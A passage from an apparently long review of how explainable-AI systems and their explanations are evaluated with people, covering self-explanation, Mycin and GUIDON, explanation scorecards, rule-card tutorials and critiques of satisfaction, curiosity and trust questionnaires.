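By 2019 the psychology team had concluded that researchers were unintentionally testing users' ability to explain a system to themselves. In their review, Mueller and colleagues warned that experimental procedures "tacitly impose on the user the burden of self-explanation". They were referring to studies that show people only local explanations and leave them to infer how the system works.

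Explaining a system to oneself can take a lot of work. Suppose a user of the invented bird classifier looks at twenty photographs, each with a heat map of the parts that most affected the answer. To learn that the classifier fails in fog, she has to notice that some maps highlight the background instead of the tail, see that these are the foggy photographs, guess that the fog hides the tail, and test the guess on the next foggy photograph. A user who looks at the same maps one by one without comparing them will learn none of this.

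An experiment that compares two heat map designs may partly measure how hard the participants thought. If more of the thoughtful people land in one group, its design will look better than it is. Random assignment and large groups reduce this risk, but they can't show whether a design failed because it was uninformative or because few people tried to interpret it.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller and colleagues criticize what they call the "spoon feeding" approach for treating an algorithm's output as a finished explanation. They want designers to offer comparisons and cases that users can explore.

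The warning applies to any study that gives people only local explanations and then tests their general understanding. It is unclear how many studies did this, because the same paper notes that the instructions participants read at the start typically include a general description of how the AI works. Participants who read such a description had a global explanation of some sort, and were left with the easier task of connecting it to particular cases.

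Published reports seldom show whether an experiment relied on self-explanation. For *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), Hoffman's group collected 165 articles on explainable AI and found that only 11 discussed methods and results from experiments with people. None of the 33 articles it then examined closely gave the full instructions that participants received, and neither did any report from the first phase of DARPA's program. The 2019 review had already urged researchers to describe their instructions in more detail. Hoffman's group was probably right that many experiments relied on self-explanation, but without the instructions it is impossible to say how many.

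Mueller and colleagues also cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), who watched 11 data scientists use tools for interpreting machine-learning models and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign of how much people need to explain a system to themselves. The study is more direct evidence that even data scientists can fail to interpret such displays. It did not test whether prompting them to explain would have helped.

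Lamia Alam used a simulated diagnosis system to make one of the few comparisons of local and global explanations. Local explanations made people more satisfied with individual decisions at the time, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system. This fits the team's view that people don't automatically build general understanding from single cases. But participants rated their own understanding, which people can overrate.

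### Mycin's rules as a teacher

The team had run into the same problem in the 1970s, when Clancey tried to teach students with Mycin, a program built to advise physicians. Mycin explained its reasoning by printing rules. If a physician typed "why" when Mycin asked for a fact, it printed the rule it was trying to apply. If the physician typed "how" after Mycin gave a conclusion, it printed the rules behind it.

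Clancey's GUIDON used about 450 of Mycin's rules. A student played the physician on a case that Mycin had already solved, asking for test results and proposing diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with Mycin's, and about 200 other rules determined when it interrupted or gave a hint. The student therefore had to reason through the case instead of reading Mycin's reasoning.

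Clancey (1983) explained that the medical rules worked badly for teaching because of what they left out. Some, like the rule about the San Joaquin Valley, did not include the reasons behind them. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. It left out the reason, which is that the drug discolors growing teeth, so a student had to memorize the rule or guess the reason.

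The rules also left out strategy. One rule about meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked whether the patient was an alcoholic. Its author knew that young children are rarely alcoholics and put the age check first so that physicians would not be asked about alcoholism in a young child. The printed rule showed the order of the checks but not the reason for it. Mycin also worked backward from its possible conclusions, whereas physicians tend to form a few hypotheses early and ask questions that distinguish between them, so a student could learn every rule and still not know what to ask first.

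Clancey and his coworkers then built NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. It could explain the purpose of a question it asked, such as helping to tell two diseases apart.

Readers of Mycin's printed rules had to supply the reasons themselves, as readers of heat maps do today. Mycin's readers had an easier job, because the printed rule had actually produced the conclusion and a medical expert could supply the missing reason. With a deep network, there may be no expert who knows the reason.

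Clancey and Hoffman (2021) drew lessons for explainable AI from decades of research on intelligent tutoring systems, programs that adapt their teaching to the learner. As *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* summarizes these lessons, an effective tutor lets learners compare cases, helps them combine fragments of knowledge into general patterns, and gets them to reflect on experience. To do this, the program needs models of the subject, the task, the AI system, and the learner's understanding of the task.

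Few developers of explainable AI could supply all of these. Clancey could inspect Mycin's rules and list what a student had yet to learn, because people had written the rules. Nobody has such a list for a deep network, so a developer must either test it to find its regularities or leave that to the user.

### A scale for helping users explain

Klein, Hoffman and Mueller devised their scorecard during discussions with DARPA's technical teams early in the program. The scorecard ranks a system by the most advanced kind of material the system gives users who are trying to understand it. Mueller and colleagues listed eight levels in their paper on principles, counting "no explanation" as the first. Hoffman's group revised the levels in 2023. The examples in the table apply the revised levels to the invented bird classifier.

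| Revised level | What the system offers | Example | Place in the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Nothing | The answer "raven" alone | 1 |
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | A heat map over the tail | 2 |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Photographs of ravens it recognized | 3 |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Ravens it called crows | 6 |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | The points it gives each feature | 5 |
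| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | "Fog hid the tail" | 8 |
| 6. Exploration | Contrasts that show what would change the answer | The user alters the tail and sees the new answer | 7, as "comparisons" |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way for user and system to correct each other | The user says a heat map is unhelpful, and the system improves it | None |

The earlier list also had a level for general descriptions of how the AI works, which the revision dropped. The revision moved failures from above the AI's reasoning to below it. Hoffman's group values failures because they help users reject a wrong theory of the system. Examples of success can fit several theories, and they may raise a user's trust without good grounds.

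Three raters scored 34 systems from the 33 articles. Two began with the earlier list and agreed on only about half the systems. Discussion raised their agreement to 70 percent, partly by settling what counted as a success. For example, a movie recommender does not succeed just by reporting how many people liked a film. A third rater then joined, and the group stopped assuming that a system at one level must also offer everything below it. Agreement between pairs of raters then ranged from 70 to 87 percent, and further discussion brought it to 100 percent. But the raters were rewriting the definitions as they scored, so the final figure doesn't show that a developer working alone would assign the same levels.

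Some scores support this doubt. The raters gave Level 6 to an image-search system in which the user marks which results belong to a category, but Level 7 to a system that another article describes in almost the same terms. They also put several systems at Level 6, which is named "exploration", because the program generated counterfactuals, such as the income that would have gotten an applicant a loan, although the user could not necessarily choose what to change.

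A system's score is the level of its best feature, so the score also may not show which other features are missing. A system that offers counterfactuals but never shows an error scores 6, while one that shows and explains each of its errors scores 5, though it may be more useful to an analyst who needs to know when to doubt the AI.

Eleven of the articles reached Level 6 or 7, and five of those dated from 2020 or later. Hoffman's group sees this as a sign of progress because five of DARPA's eleven technical teams had offered only surface features early in the program. But the systems in the articles differ from the teams' early systems in more than date. The raters had meant to cover 2019 to 2021, but their set includes articles from as early as 2016.

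Neither paper tests whether systems at higher levels give users better mental models, and Hoffman's group lists this as an open question. Mueller and colleagues do not claim that the order shows which level works best in any particular case, though they suppose that higher levels generally help more. The loan-decision experiment gives some reason for caution, since its participants found counterfactuals (Level 6) harder to understand than lists of features (Level 1).

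The scorecard may still be useful as a checklist. A developer whose system shows only heat maps can see from it that adding a page of errors would take little work. DARPA's teams generally found the scorecard interesting, but developers' reactions provide no evidence about users.

### Tutorials, a question board and a browser

*Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) describes other ways to help users, which don't require a program to generate explanations. One is the cognitive tutorial, a short course on an AI system's strengths and failures, written by people who have studied how it behaves. Users then have less to work out for themselves, because someone else has already found the patterns.

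Anne Linja, a doctoral student of Mueller's, tested a version of this method in *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023). She gave people a "rule card" with an approximate if-then rule about what a system does. An invented example, for a program that reads handwritten digits, is "If the top of a 4 is closed, the program usually calls it a 9." The card also includes examples where the rule holds, conditions that change the result, the rule's probability and the reason behind it. Learners then predict the system's answers to practice cases and get immediate feedback before taking a test.

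Linja ran four studies with programs that classify handwritten digits, using easily confused pairs such as 3 and 2 or 4 and 9. A fifth study was about Tesla's driver-assistance software, marketed as Full Self-Driving. Linja collected problems that drivers reported on social media and wrote rules about how the car chooses lanes and when it approaches things timidly. Each participant went through more than one training condition, and Linja varied which rules were assigned to each condition. Participants predicted the car's behavior more accurately after training with cards stating the rules.

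These studies provide the most direct evidence that an aid from the team or its associates helped users predict an AI system's behavior. But the rule card states the general pattern outright and leaves learners to practice applying it. The gain therefore supports giving people a good global explanation with practice, but it doesn't show that they learn more by finding the pattern themselves. Predicting what a car will do from a description is also easier than deciding when to take over the driving.

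The method depends on somebody finding the rules, and a software update can make them false. Linja calls it a low-cost form of training, which is fair for a single card, but somebody has to repeat the work for each version of a system that changes often.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that an algorithm selected, with discouraging results. The study used a machine-learning model to teach people to spot deceptive reviews, then tested them without the model's help. Accuracy reached about 60 percent after every kind of tutorial, which was better than with no training, but the researchers judged the benefit small. Even so, 73.8 percent of 400 participants called the tutorial useful, and in one group about 90 percent did, so a developer who relied on users' opinions would have thought the tutorials a success. These tutorials taught people the model's task, while Linja's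 teach the model's failures, so the results don't refute her approach.

The team also built tools for users who prefer to find failures themselves or ask someone who already has. Its Discovery platform lets people browse a system's results and look for patterns in what it gets right and wrong. Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Collaborative Explainable AI*, point out that most of the explanations users come up with are lost because they never share them. They built a website, modeled on forums such as StackExchange, where users could ask and answer questions about why an AI system behaved oddly. Their evaluation examined what kinds of explanation the site supports. It would take a different experiment to find out whether people who use such a site rely on an AI system more wisely.

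On a forum, one curious user can save the others some work. Forums may also spread mistakes, because readers can approve a plausible wrong answer without testing it. The remote-control theory of the door screens, for example, would have sounded convincing on a forum.

### Making users think first

Other researchers have tried to get people to reason for themselves by changing when and how they receive an AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed bad advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation straight away. They also disliked the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

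Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments on whether people learn from AI advice about nutrition. People who saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation made better choices but showed no learning on later questions. The same was true of people who chose first and saw the recommendation afterward. People who saw only the explanation and had to decide for themselves made better choices and also learned. This fits Chi's account, because the missing recommendation left a gap they had to fill. The benefit may not carry over to an analyst's job, because an analyst who can't see the algorithm's recommendation can't learn when it is wrong.

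A system can also explain by asking users a question. Danry and colleagues (2023) showed 204 people statements whose reasoning was sometimes flawed. People judged the logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated why the reasoning was good or bad.

Chatbots have made it easier to skip the thinking altogether. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice sessions in mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on an exam taken alone. Others used a version that gave hints from teachers and withheld the answers, so they had to reason for themselves. They scored 127 percent higher in practice, but only about as well on the exam as students without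 AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar drawback among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library, against 67 percent for those who worked without one. Users who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, did better than those who handed the work over to it. Because these users chose to work that way, as Chi's good physics students did, an experiment would have to assign the habit to show how much it helps.

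In all of these studies, people were learning about food, logic, mathematics or programming, and the researchers did not test whether they had learned where the AI goes wrong. A researcher could test this by adapting Chi's 1994 design. Half of a system's users would explain each of its answers to themselves, including the wrong ones, and then all of the users would try to predict its next mistakes.

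## What counted as a good explanation, and how was it measured?

When researchers test whether users can predict an AI system's next mistakes, they judge an explanation by what people can do after receiving it. The psychology team defined explanation in much the same way. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". On this view, as in the team's literature review, the user's knowledge, goals and situation matter as much as the material presented.

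For example, an engineer who wants to know why the invented bird classifier labels a crow a raven would learn a good deal from its score table. A beginner who can't tell a wedge-shaped tail from a fan-shaped one would learn nothing from it. An experienced birdwatcher could follow the table and still not know whether to trust the program on a foggy morning.

Mueller and colleagues cite Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2016), who showed how learners' goals determine what counts as a good explanation. They also summarize the computer scientist Ed Felten's four types of complaint about algorithms: that they are secret, that they are too complex for a layperson, that they reach unreasonable decisions from defensible information, or that they seem unjust. A clear description of the program may settle a complaint about complexity. But someone who already understands how a sentencing program works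 and thinks it is unjust wants to know how its decisions fit the law or a moral code.

If an explanation is whatever produces understanding, nobody can tell whether something is an explanation just by reading it. Taken strictly, this definition also excludes a correct account that nobody understands, and it might include a false account that helps people better predict what a system does. The team did not go that far, since it counted accuracy among the features of a good explanation. It therefore needed to measure both the explanation and its effect on the user.

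### Ten questions users ask

Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that prompt people to seek an explanation, each with the goal behind it.

| Question | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| How do I use it? | To get the main task done |
| How does it work? | Satisfaction at understanding the system in general |
| What did it just do? | Satisfaction at understanding one decision |
| What does it achieve? | To understand the system's functions and uses |
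| What will it do next? | A feeling of trust, because the system is observable and predictable |
| How much effort will this take? | A feeling of being effective and getting the task done |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | To avoid mistakes |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | To reduce errors |
| What would it have done if x were different? | To satisfy curiosity about the system |
| Why didn't it do z? | To satisfy curiosity about one decision |

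The list overlaps with DARPA's six questions but adds others that have little to do with an algorithm's reasons, such as how to use the system and how much effort it will take. A heat map helps answer "What did it just do?" and perhaps "Why didn't it do z?", but a user who wants to know what to do about a wrong answer may need someone to call or a second opinion.

Four of the ten goals are feelings. A person can feel satisfied that they understand a system when they don't, so a designer could meet those four goals as written without teaching the user anything. Some of the team's questionnaires have the same weakness.

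### Features that conflict

The team collected the features of a good explanation from earlier writers, and used "goodness" to mean the extent to which an explanation has them. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in an online toolkit for explainable AI, describes good explanations as plausible, internally consistent, accurate, clear, focused, useful to the intended user, and appropriately detailed. Hoffman's 2019 slides also list completeness, succinctness and predictability among the criteria in the literature.

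A single explanation can rarely have all of these features. Suppose a classifier labels birds as gulls mainly because there is water in the background. An accurate explanation would sound implausible to a birdwatcher, who would expect the label to depend on the bird. An explanation that cited the bird's white plumage would sound plausible but be false. She needs the accurate explanation, because she could learn from it that the classifier might also label ducks as gulls.

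Completeness also has to be balanced against brevity. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, people rated the complexity of explanations from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex). The most satisfying explanations clustered near zero, and the least satisfying were more often at one of the extremes. Satisfaction also rose with ratings of completeness, so people wanted explanations that were complete without being complicated. Mueller and colleagues mention another reason for leaving things out, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Explaining something the listener already understands may suggest that they don't understand it.

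The choice between accuracy and a useful simplification is easier to judge with numbers. In the image-labeling example, a user who followed the simple rule "trust it by day only" got 170 of 200 pictures right, 90 by accepting the system's daytime answers and 80 by working alone at night. If street lamps light 40 of the night pictures, and the system gets 36 of those right but only 24 of the 60 dark ones, then "trust it by day and under street lamps" is a more accurate rule. A user who follows it gets 174 right, 90 by day, 36 under street lamps and 48 by working alone on the dark pictures.

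A user who applies the longer rule correctly can expect to get four more pictures right. But a user who mistook ten dark pictures for lit ones, and accepted the system's answers to them, would expect to get four of the ten right instead of eight, which would cancel the gain. A designer can't decide how much detail to give by examining the explanation alone, because the right amount depends on how well users can apply it.

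### From explanation to performance

Hoffman and colleagues describe a chain of effects from an explanation to a result. Instruction gives users an initial mental model of the task and the system. Experience, including explanations from the system, refines that model. With a better model, users should perform better and develop appropriate trust, which means relying on the system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. The team presents the chain as a hypothesis, and each step needs its own measurement. The 2023 journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues), lists six things to assess.

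| What researchers assess | How | Whose judgment or behavior it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Checklist | Researchers who did not build the system |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire | Users who have worked with the system |
| Mental model | Predictions, interviews, diagrams and other tasks | Users |
| Curiosity | Checklist | Users, whenever they ask for an explanation |
| Trust and reliance | Questionnaire, preferably repeated | Users |
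| Performance | Records of the work | User and system together |

The chain can break at any step. Users may find "weak at night" clear and satisfying but forget it, as the office workers forgot most of the signals on the door screens. Or they may remember it but still accept every answer when they are busy. An experimenter who measured only satisfaction and performance would see good ratings and poor results, without knowing whether users had learned nothing from the explanation or had learned something they didn't use.

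Earlier experiments also give reason to doubt that good mental models and good performance go together. Hoffman and colleagues cite St.-Cyr and Burns (2002), who found that people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not correspondingly good at predicting it. They also cite Berry and Broadbent (1984), whose participants could control a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or wrongly. The team therefore says researchers should not assume that performance reveals the quality of a user's mental model.

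It suggests testing this by eliciting the mental models of 10 to 12 participants. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone. That would save much work, but the sample is small. With 12 people, a correlation has to reach about .58 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link between understanding and performance could easily go undetected, and a strong observed correlation could be partly due to chance.

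### The goodness checklist

The goodness checklist has seven yes-or-no statements, including that the explanation is sufficiently detailed and that it lets the reader know how accurate or reliable the software is. The team intends the checklist for researchers or subject experts who did not help build the system, so that they can independently check a developer's claim to have produced good explanations.

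Four of the checklist's seven statements are about what the explanation does for "me". The judge has to answer as the user would, although by the team's own definition the answer depends on who the user is. An expert in machine learning may call an explanation clear when an intelligence analyst could not follow it. The checklist is more useful for catching obvious faults early, such as an explanation that gives no indication of the system's accuracy.

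XAITK reports that researchers have evaluated the checklist's validity, meaning whether it measures what it should, but that data on its reliability would be useful. Without such data, nobody knows whether two judges would tick the same boxes. Two of the three people who rated systems on the team's scorecard at first agreed with each other on only about half the cases, which suggests that independent judges might not agree on the checklist either.

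### The satisfaction scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand a system or process explained to them. The scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). They include "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" and "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the tool". The statements closely resemble those in the checklist, but users rate them after working with the system.

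The team began with nine draft statements and showed them to 35 people at a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers. Each person marked every statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The team turned the answers into a ratio that runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when more than half the raters endorse a statement. The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists, 0.57 among the "others" group, and 0.43 among both people with doctorates and those who called themselves researchers.

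Hoffman and colleagues took these figures as reasonably high agreement, but two of the four are below 0.50, the critical value they cite. They also counted "useful" answers together with "essential" ones, while C. H. Lawshe, who devised the method, counted only "essential", so their ratios are a more lenient measure than usual. The raters were mostly people who build or study such systems. Three called themselves psychologists, and one was a test pilot, who was probably the closest of the raters to the users DARPA had in mind.

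The statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confused many raters, and the team dropped it. It was the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so without it, a person who agrees with everything, out of politeness or haste, gives the explanation the highest possible score.

The team then reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale, usually from 0 to 1, and 0.86 is a good result. But the paper reports the figure straight after the judgments from the DARPA meeting and names no other respondents, so it seems to describe how consistently raters judged the statements' relevance, not how consistently users answered them. The team also reported an average correlation between statements of 0.71. Eight statements with that correlation would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86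 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43, so one of the two reported figures is probably a mistake.

### Eight volunteers and a cruise control

The researchers next tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how a car's cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes, and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight students and junior researchers at the Florida institute rated the explanations.

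The two accounts of cruise control show what the team valued. The good one leaves out most of the machinery but prepares the driver better for a steep hill, because it includes the fact that the device can stop accelerating when the car goes downhill but doesn't apply the brakes. The bad one mentions a "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor" and describes the device as keeping the engine at a constant speed. A driver who believed the second claim would expect the car to change speed whenever it changed gear.

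The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large (d = 1.5) but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .08). Scores for the bad explanations also varied more than three times as much as scores for the good ones, so some volunteers were much more satisfied with the bad explanations than others were. Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40, so the scale or its scoring must have differed from the version the team published.

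Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that people tend to rate explanations carefully written by experts higher than ones researchers deliberately spoiled. None of the three topics was a machine-learning system, and two working explanations of the same system would differ much less than these did. The test also doesn't show whether anyone learned more from the good explanations, because the volunteers gave ratings and didn't have to predict or decide anything.

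Later researchers have used the scale, but the evidence on its consistency is mixed. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.746 and describes it as adequate. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a user study in which every participant received all eight statements, reworded to refer to "the trained model".

One of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is useful for the user's goals, but the scale doesn't record what the user wanted to know. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was poor or that a good explanation answered a question the user didn't have. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach's *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* provides questionnaires on how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need. A researcher could use them to separate the two cases by checking whether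 dissatisfied users had needed more information than they got.

### Curiosity

Few experimenters ask why a user wanted an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues thought they should, because curiosity drives people to seek explanations. People become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge or when something contradicts their expectations. Existing questionnaires treat curiosity as a lasting trait, with items such as "I like to discover new places to go". The team instead wanted to know what had made someone curious about a particular output.

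Its curiosity checklist gives six reasons for wanting an explanation, and users tick any that apply each time they request one. Four of the reasons match questions in the team's list of ten, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next. Of the other two, one is that users want to check their understanding, and the other reads "I was surprised by the AI's actions and want to know what I missed".

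The answers could help a system choose what to explain. A user of the bird classifier who ticks "I want to know why the AI did not make some other decision" needs a comparison between the AI's answer and another bird, so the system could ask which bird the user expected. If many users tick the box about surprise after the same kind of picture, the developer learns that the system's decisions on those pictures need explaining.

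Hoffman and colleagues also warn that explanations can suppress curiosity. An explanation may overwhelm people with detail, leave too many loose ends, make people shy about how little they know, or come from a system that doesn't let them ask questions. The checklist can't easily detect this, because people who have lost interest stop asking for explanations and so stop filling it in, and a researcher would have to notice the missing requests. The team suggested using the number of ticks to measure the depth of someone's curiosity, but a confused or careless person may also tick every box. Their paper gives no reliability figure for the checklist.

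*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) starts from the idea that explanations feel good to receive or produce, and that this feeling might encourage further inquiry. If it does, a satisfying explanation is valuable partly because it leads to more questions. But a user who feels that everything is clear has less reason to look for the places where the system fails.

### The trust scale

Researchers on automation most often use John Lee and Katrina See's (2004) definition of trust, the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows from that attitude. Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and people who trust it too little fail to use it when it would help.

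Hoffman and colleagues want users to know when to trust a system and when to mistrust it, and they think a user normally trusts it for some tasks while mistrusting it for others. They also treat trust as a process, so they recommend measuring it repeatedly during an experiment instead of once at the end. In their example, a cautious user gets a good explanation and justifiably begins to trust the system. Then the system, a deep network, makes a mistake that no person would make, and the user starts to doubt everything it produces. More explanations and some exploration may bring the user back to appropriate trust.

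To build a questionnaire, the team went through existing trust scales and discarded what did not fit. One scale, for people who work with robots, covered whether the machine was friendly and could tell friend from foe. Another had the statement "I would feel a sense of loss if the system was unavailable". Most of the eight statements the team kept came from a French study of how drivers learn to use cruise control. The eight include "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" and "I am wary of the tool", the only one for which agreement means less trust.

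The team did not test the new scale. They argued that it must be reliable because its statements overlap with those of older, highly reliable scales, and that they could safely assume its content was valid for a similar reason. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) object in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that combining statements from tested questionnaires doesn't automatically produce a sound questionnaire, and they tested the scale themselves.

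In one study, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one gave answers such as that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the team's trust scale and an older one by Jian and colleagues, the most widely used in research on people and AI.

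The team's scale did well, with an alpha of 0.95 and answers that mostly fitted the assumption that all eight statements measure one thing. The older scale did not fit that assumption. It worked better as two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, after Scharowski and colleagues removed two of its 12 statements.

These results come from an unusually large and careful study, but its conditions favored consistent answers. Scharowski and colleagues analyzed ratings of good and bad systems together. People who have just seen a car ignore a pedestrian will probably rate it low on everything, including predictability, and those who have seen a faultless drive will rate it high. This contrast alone makes ratings of the different statements rise and fall together. The participants also only watched videos, while Hoffman and colleagues designed the scale for people with considerable experience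 of the system.

Neither study tested whether the scale can identify appropriate trust, and the scale's wording suggests that it can't. One statement is "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which nobody should agree with about the image-labeling system, because it is wrong on 50 of 200 pictures. Someone who follows its every answer would agree and score higher than someone who trusts it only on daytime pictures, even though the second person would label 20 more pictures correctly. A high score shows that a person trusts the system a lot, but whether that much trust is appropriate depends on the system.

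Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring distrust as well as trust, because users are right to distrust an untrustworthy system. They cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires, and another that only 6 percent of papers on people and AI measure and report distrust. Separate questionnaires for trust and distrust would still measure the user's attitude to the system as a whole. To find out whether the user trusts it in the right situations, an experimenter has to ask about day and night separately, or see which answers the user accepts.

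### Satisfied users who have learned little

The main objection to measuring success by ratings is that people can be satisfied with explanations that teach them nothing. Most users of the tutorials on deceptive reviews called them useful, though the tutorials barely improved their accuracy. Psychologists have also found that jargon can make a scientific explanation more satisfying to laypeople even as it makes the explanation harder for them to understand. If so, the researchers had some reason to worry that the electric motor in the bad account of cruise control would impress the volunteers.

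Asking users whether they understood an explanation adds little to asking whether it satisfied them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two ways of explaining why a program had flagged a review as fake, by highlighting words or by describing the reasons in sentences. They clearly found the sentences more satisfying. But their ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, far above the study's own limit for treating two qualities as separate. The researchers still kept them separate because earlier work does. The ideas may differ, but the participants' answers hardly distinguished them.

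Hoffman and colleagues wrote that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations, in the sense that they will adopt a system simply because it offers explanations. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but only when it results from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

The team judged an explanation by how well the person and the machine perform together, which it calls work system performance. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues recommended measuring this instead of testing the AI or the user alone. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, describe automation as one capability of a larger system that combines human and machine abilities, and say that empirical evaluation is needed to realize the promise of an investment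 in AI.

The image-labeling example shows why joint performance is a better test than counting good and bad decisions to rely on the machine. Suppose an experimenter gives a point whenever a user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. A user who accepts everything gets 150 points. A user who accepts answers only by day gets 130, with 90 points for the daytime pictures and 40 for rejecting wrong answers at night. The second user scores lower because they also reject 60 right answers at night, but they are right to rely on their own judgment then, since a person working alone labels night pictures more accurately than the system. Counting correctly labeled pictures puts the second user ahead, 170 to 150.

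Joint performance also has faults as a measure. People can do better just by following an accurate system more closely, as may have happened in the house-price experiment, so an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that they understood anything. The team proposed a useful control, comparing the full system with a version that has its explanations disabled. It also recommended measuring how well users predict the system's output in typical and unusual cases, how easily they can correct it, and how many cases they need to reach a set standard. The last measure would let researchers compare systems that do different jobs.

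But the same paper weakens the argument by suggesting that the "most powerful and direct" test may be how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt a system. It then immediately makes the observation about users who adopt a system for its shallow explanations. Adoption is then a form of satisfaction, with the same faults as the ratings. Measuring it has one use, since a system that nobody uses helps nobody, but an analyst who gladly adopts a misleading system is worse off than one who refuses it.

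Recent experimenters have collected both ratings and test results. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants completed a practice section and then a test section, and rated their satisfaction only after the test. They rated the practice ("The practice section prepared me well for the test section") separately from the AI agent ("I enjoyed the AI agent"). Researchers can therefore check whether the people who felt well prepared did well on the test. Ratings can't replace a test, but they are still useful because users who hate an explanation may ignore it.

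### How much testing is enough?

Measuring joint performance takes more work than handing out a questionnaire. It requires a working system, realistic tasks and people who can do them, and DARPA's users were busy professionals. A prototype may also change before a long series of experiments ends. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in Empirically Evaluating Human-AI Work Systems*, argue that an assessment must be effective and efficient, and that testing a prototype can't require many large experiments with complex designs. They think some constraints of laboratory research don't suit this work, and set out requirements for study design, methods, statistics and online experiments. *Requirements for the Empirical Assessment of Human-AI Work Systems*, a longer treatment by the team, has 15 requirements and adds that evaluating AI brings new constraints. Michigan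 Tech's *Shane Mueller (CLS) co-authored paper published in Wiley Online Library* (2023) summarizes the purpose of these assessments as finding out whether a work system is learnable and useful.

Developers need a threshold to judge whether a measured result is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues call this threshold a metric, to distinguish it from the measure itself. For example, a surgeon who succeeds in fewer than 90 percent of carpal tunnel operations might be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90 percent success rate would be exceptional. "Metrics come from policy", they write, so a psychologist can report that analysts catch 70 percent of false alarms, but the agency that employs the analysts has to decide whether that is good enough.

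Small experiments are easiest to justify when they test whether an explanation makes a large difference. If ten analysts with the explanation do far better than ten without it, a developer has learned enough to continue, and a bigger experiment would mostly delay the next version. A small experiment is less suited to showing that an explanation does no harm, because variation between ten people can make a moderate loss hard to detect. The team's own test of its satisfaction scale found a large difference, but with only eight volunteers the result remained uncertain.

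Small tests also tend to miss rare failures. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time will make about two mistakes in 40 cases, and if all the participants see the same 40, adding more participants won't add any more mistakes to study. Researchers can deliberately include more cases in which the system fails, in keeping with the team's advice to examine unusual ones. They can then see whether users notice the failures, but users' overall score no longer estimates how well they would do at work, where failures are rare and easier to overlook.

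## Could a theory predict which explanation would work?

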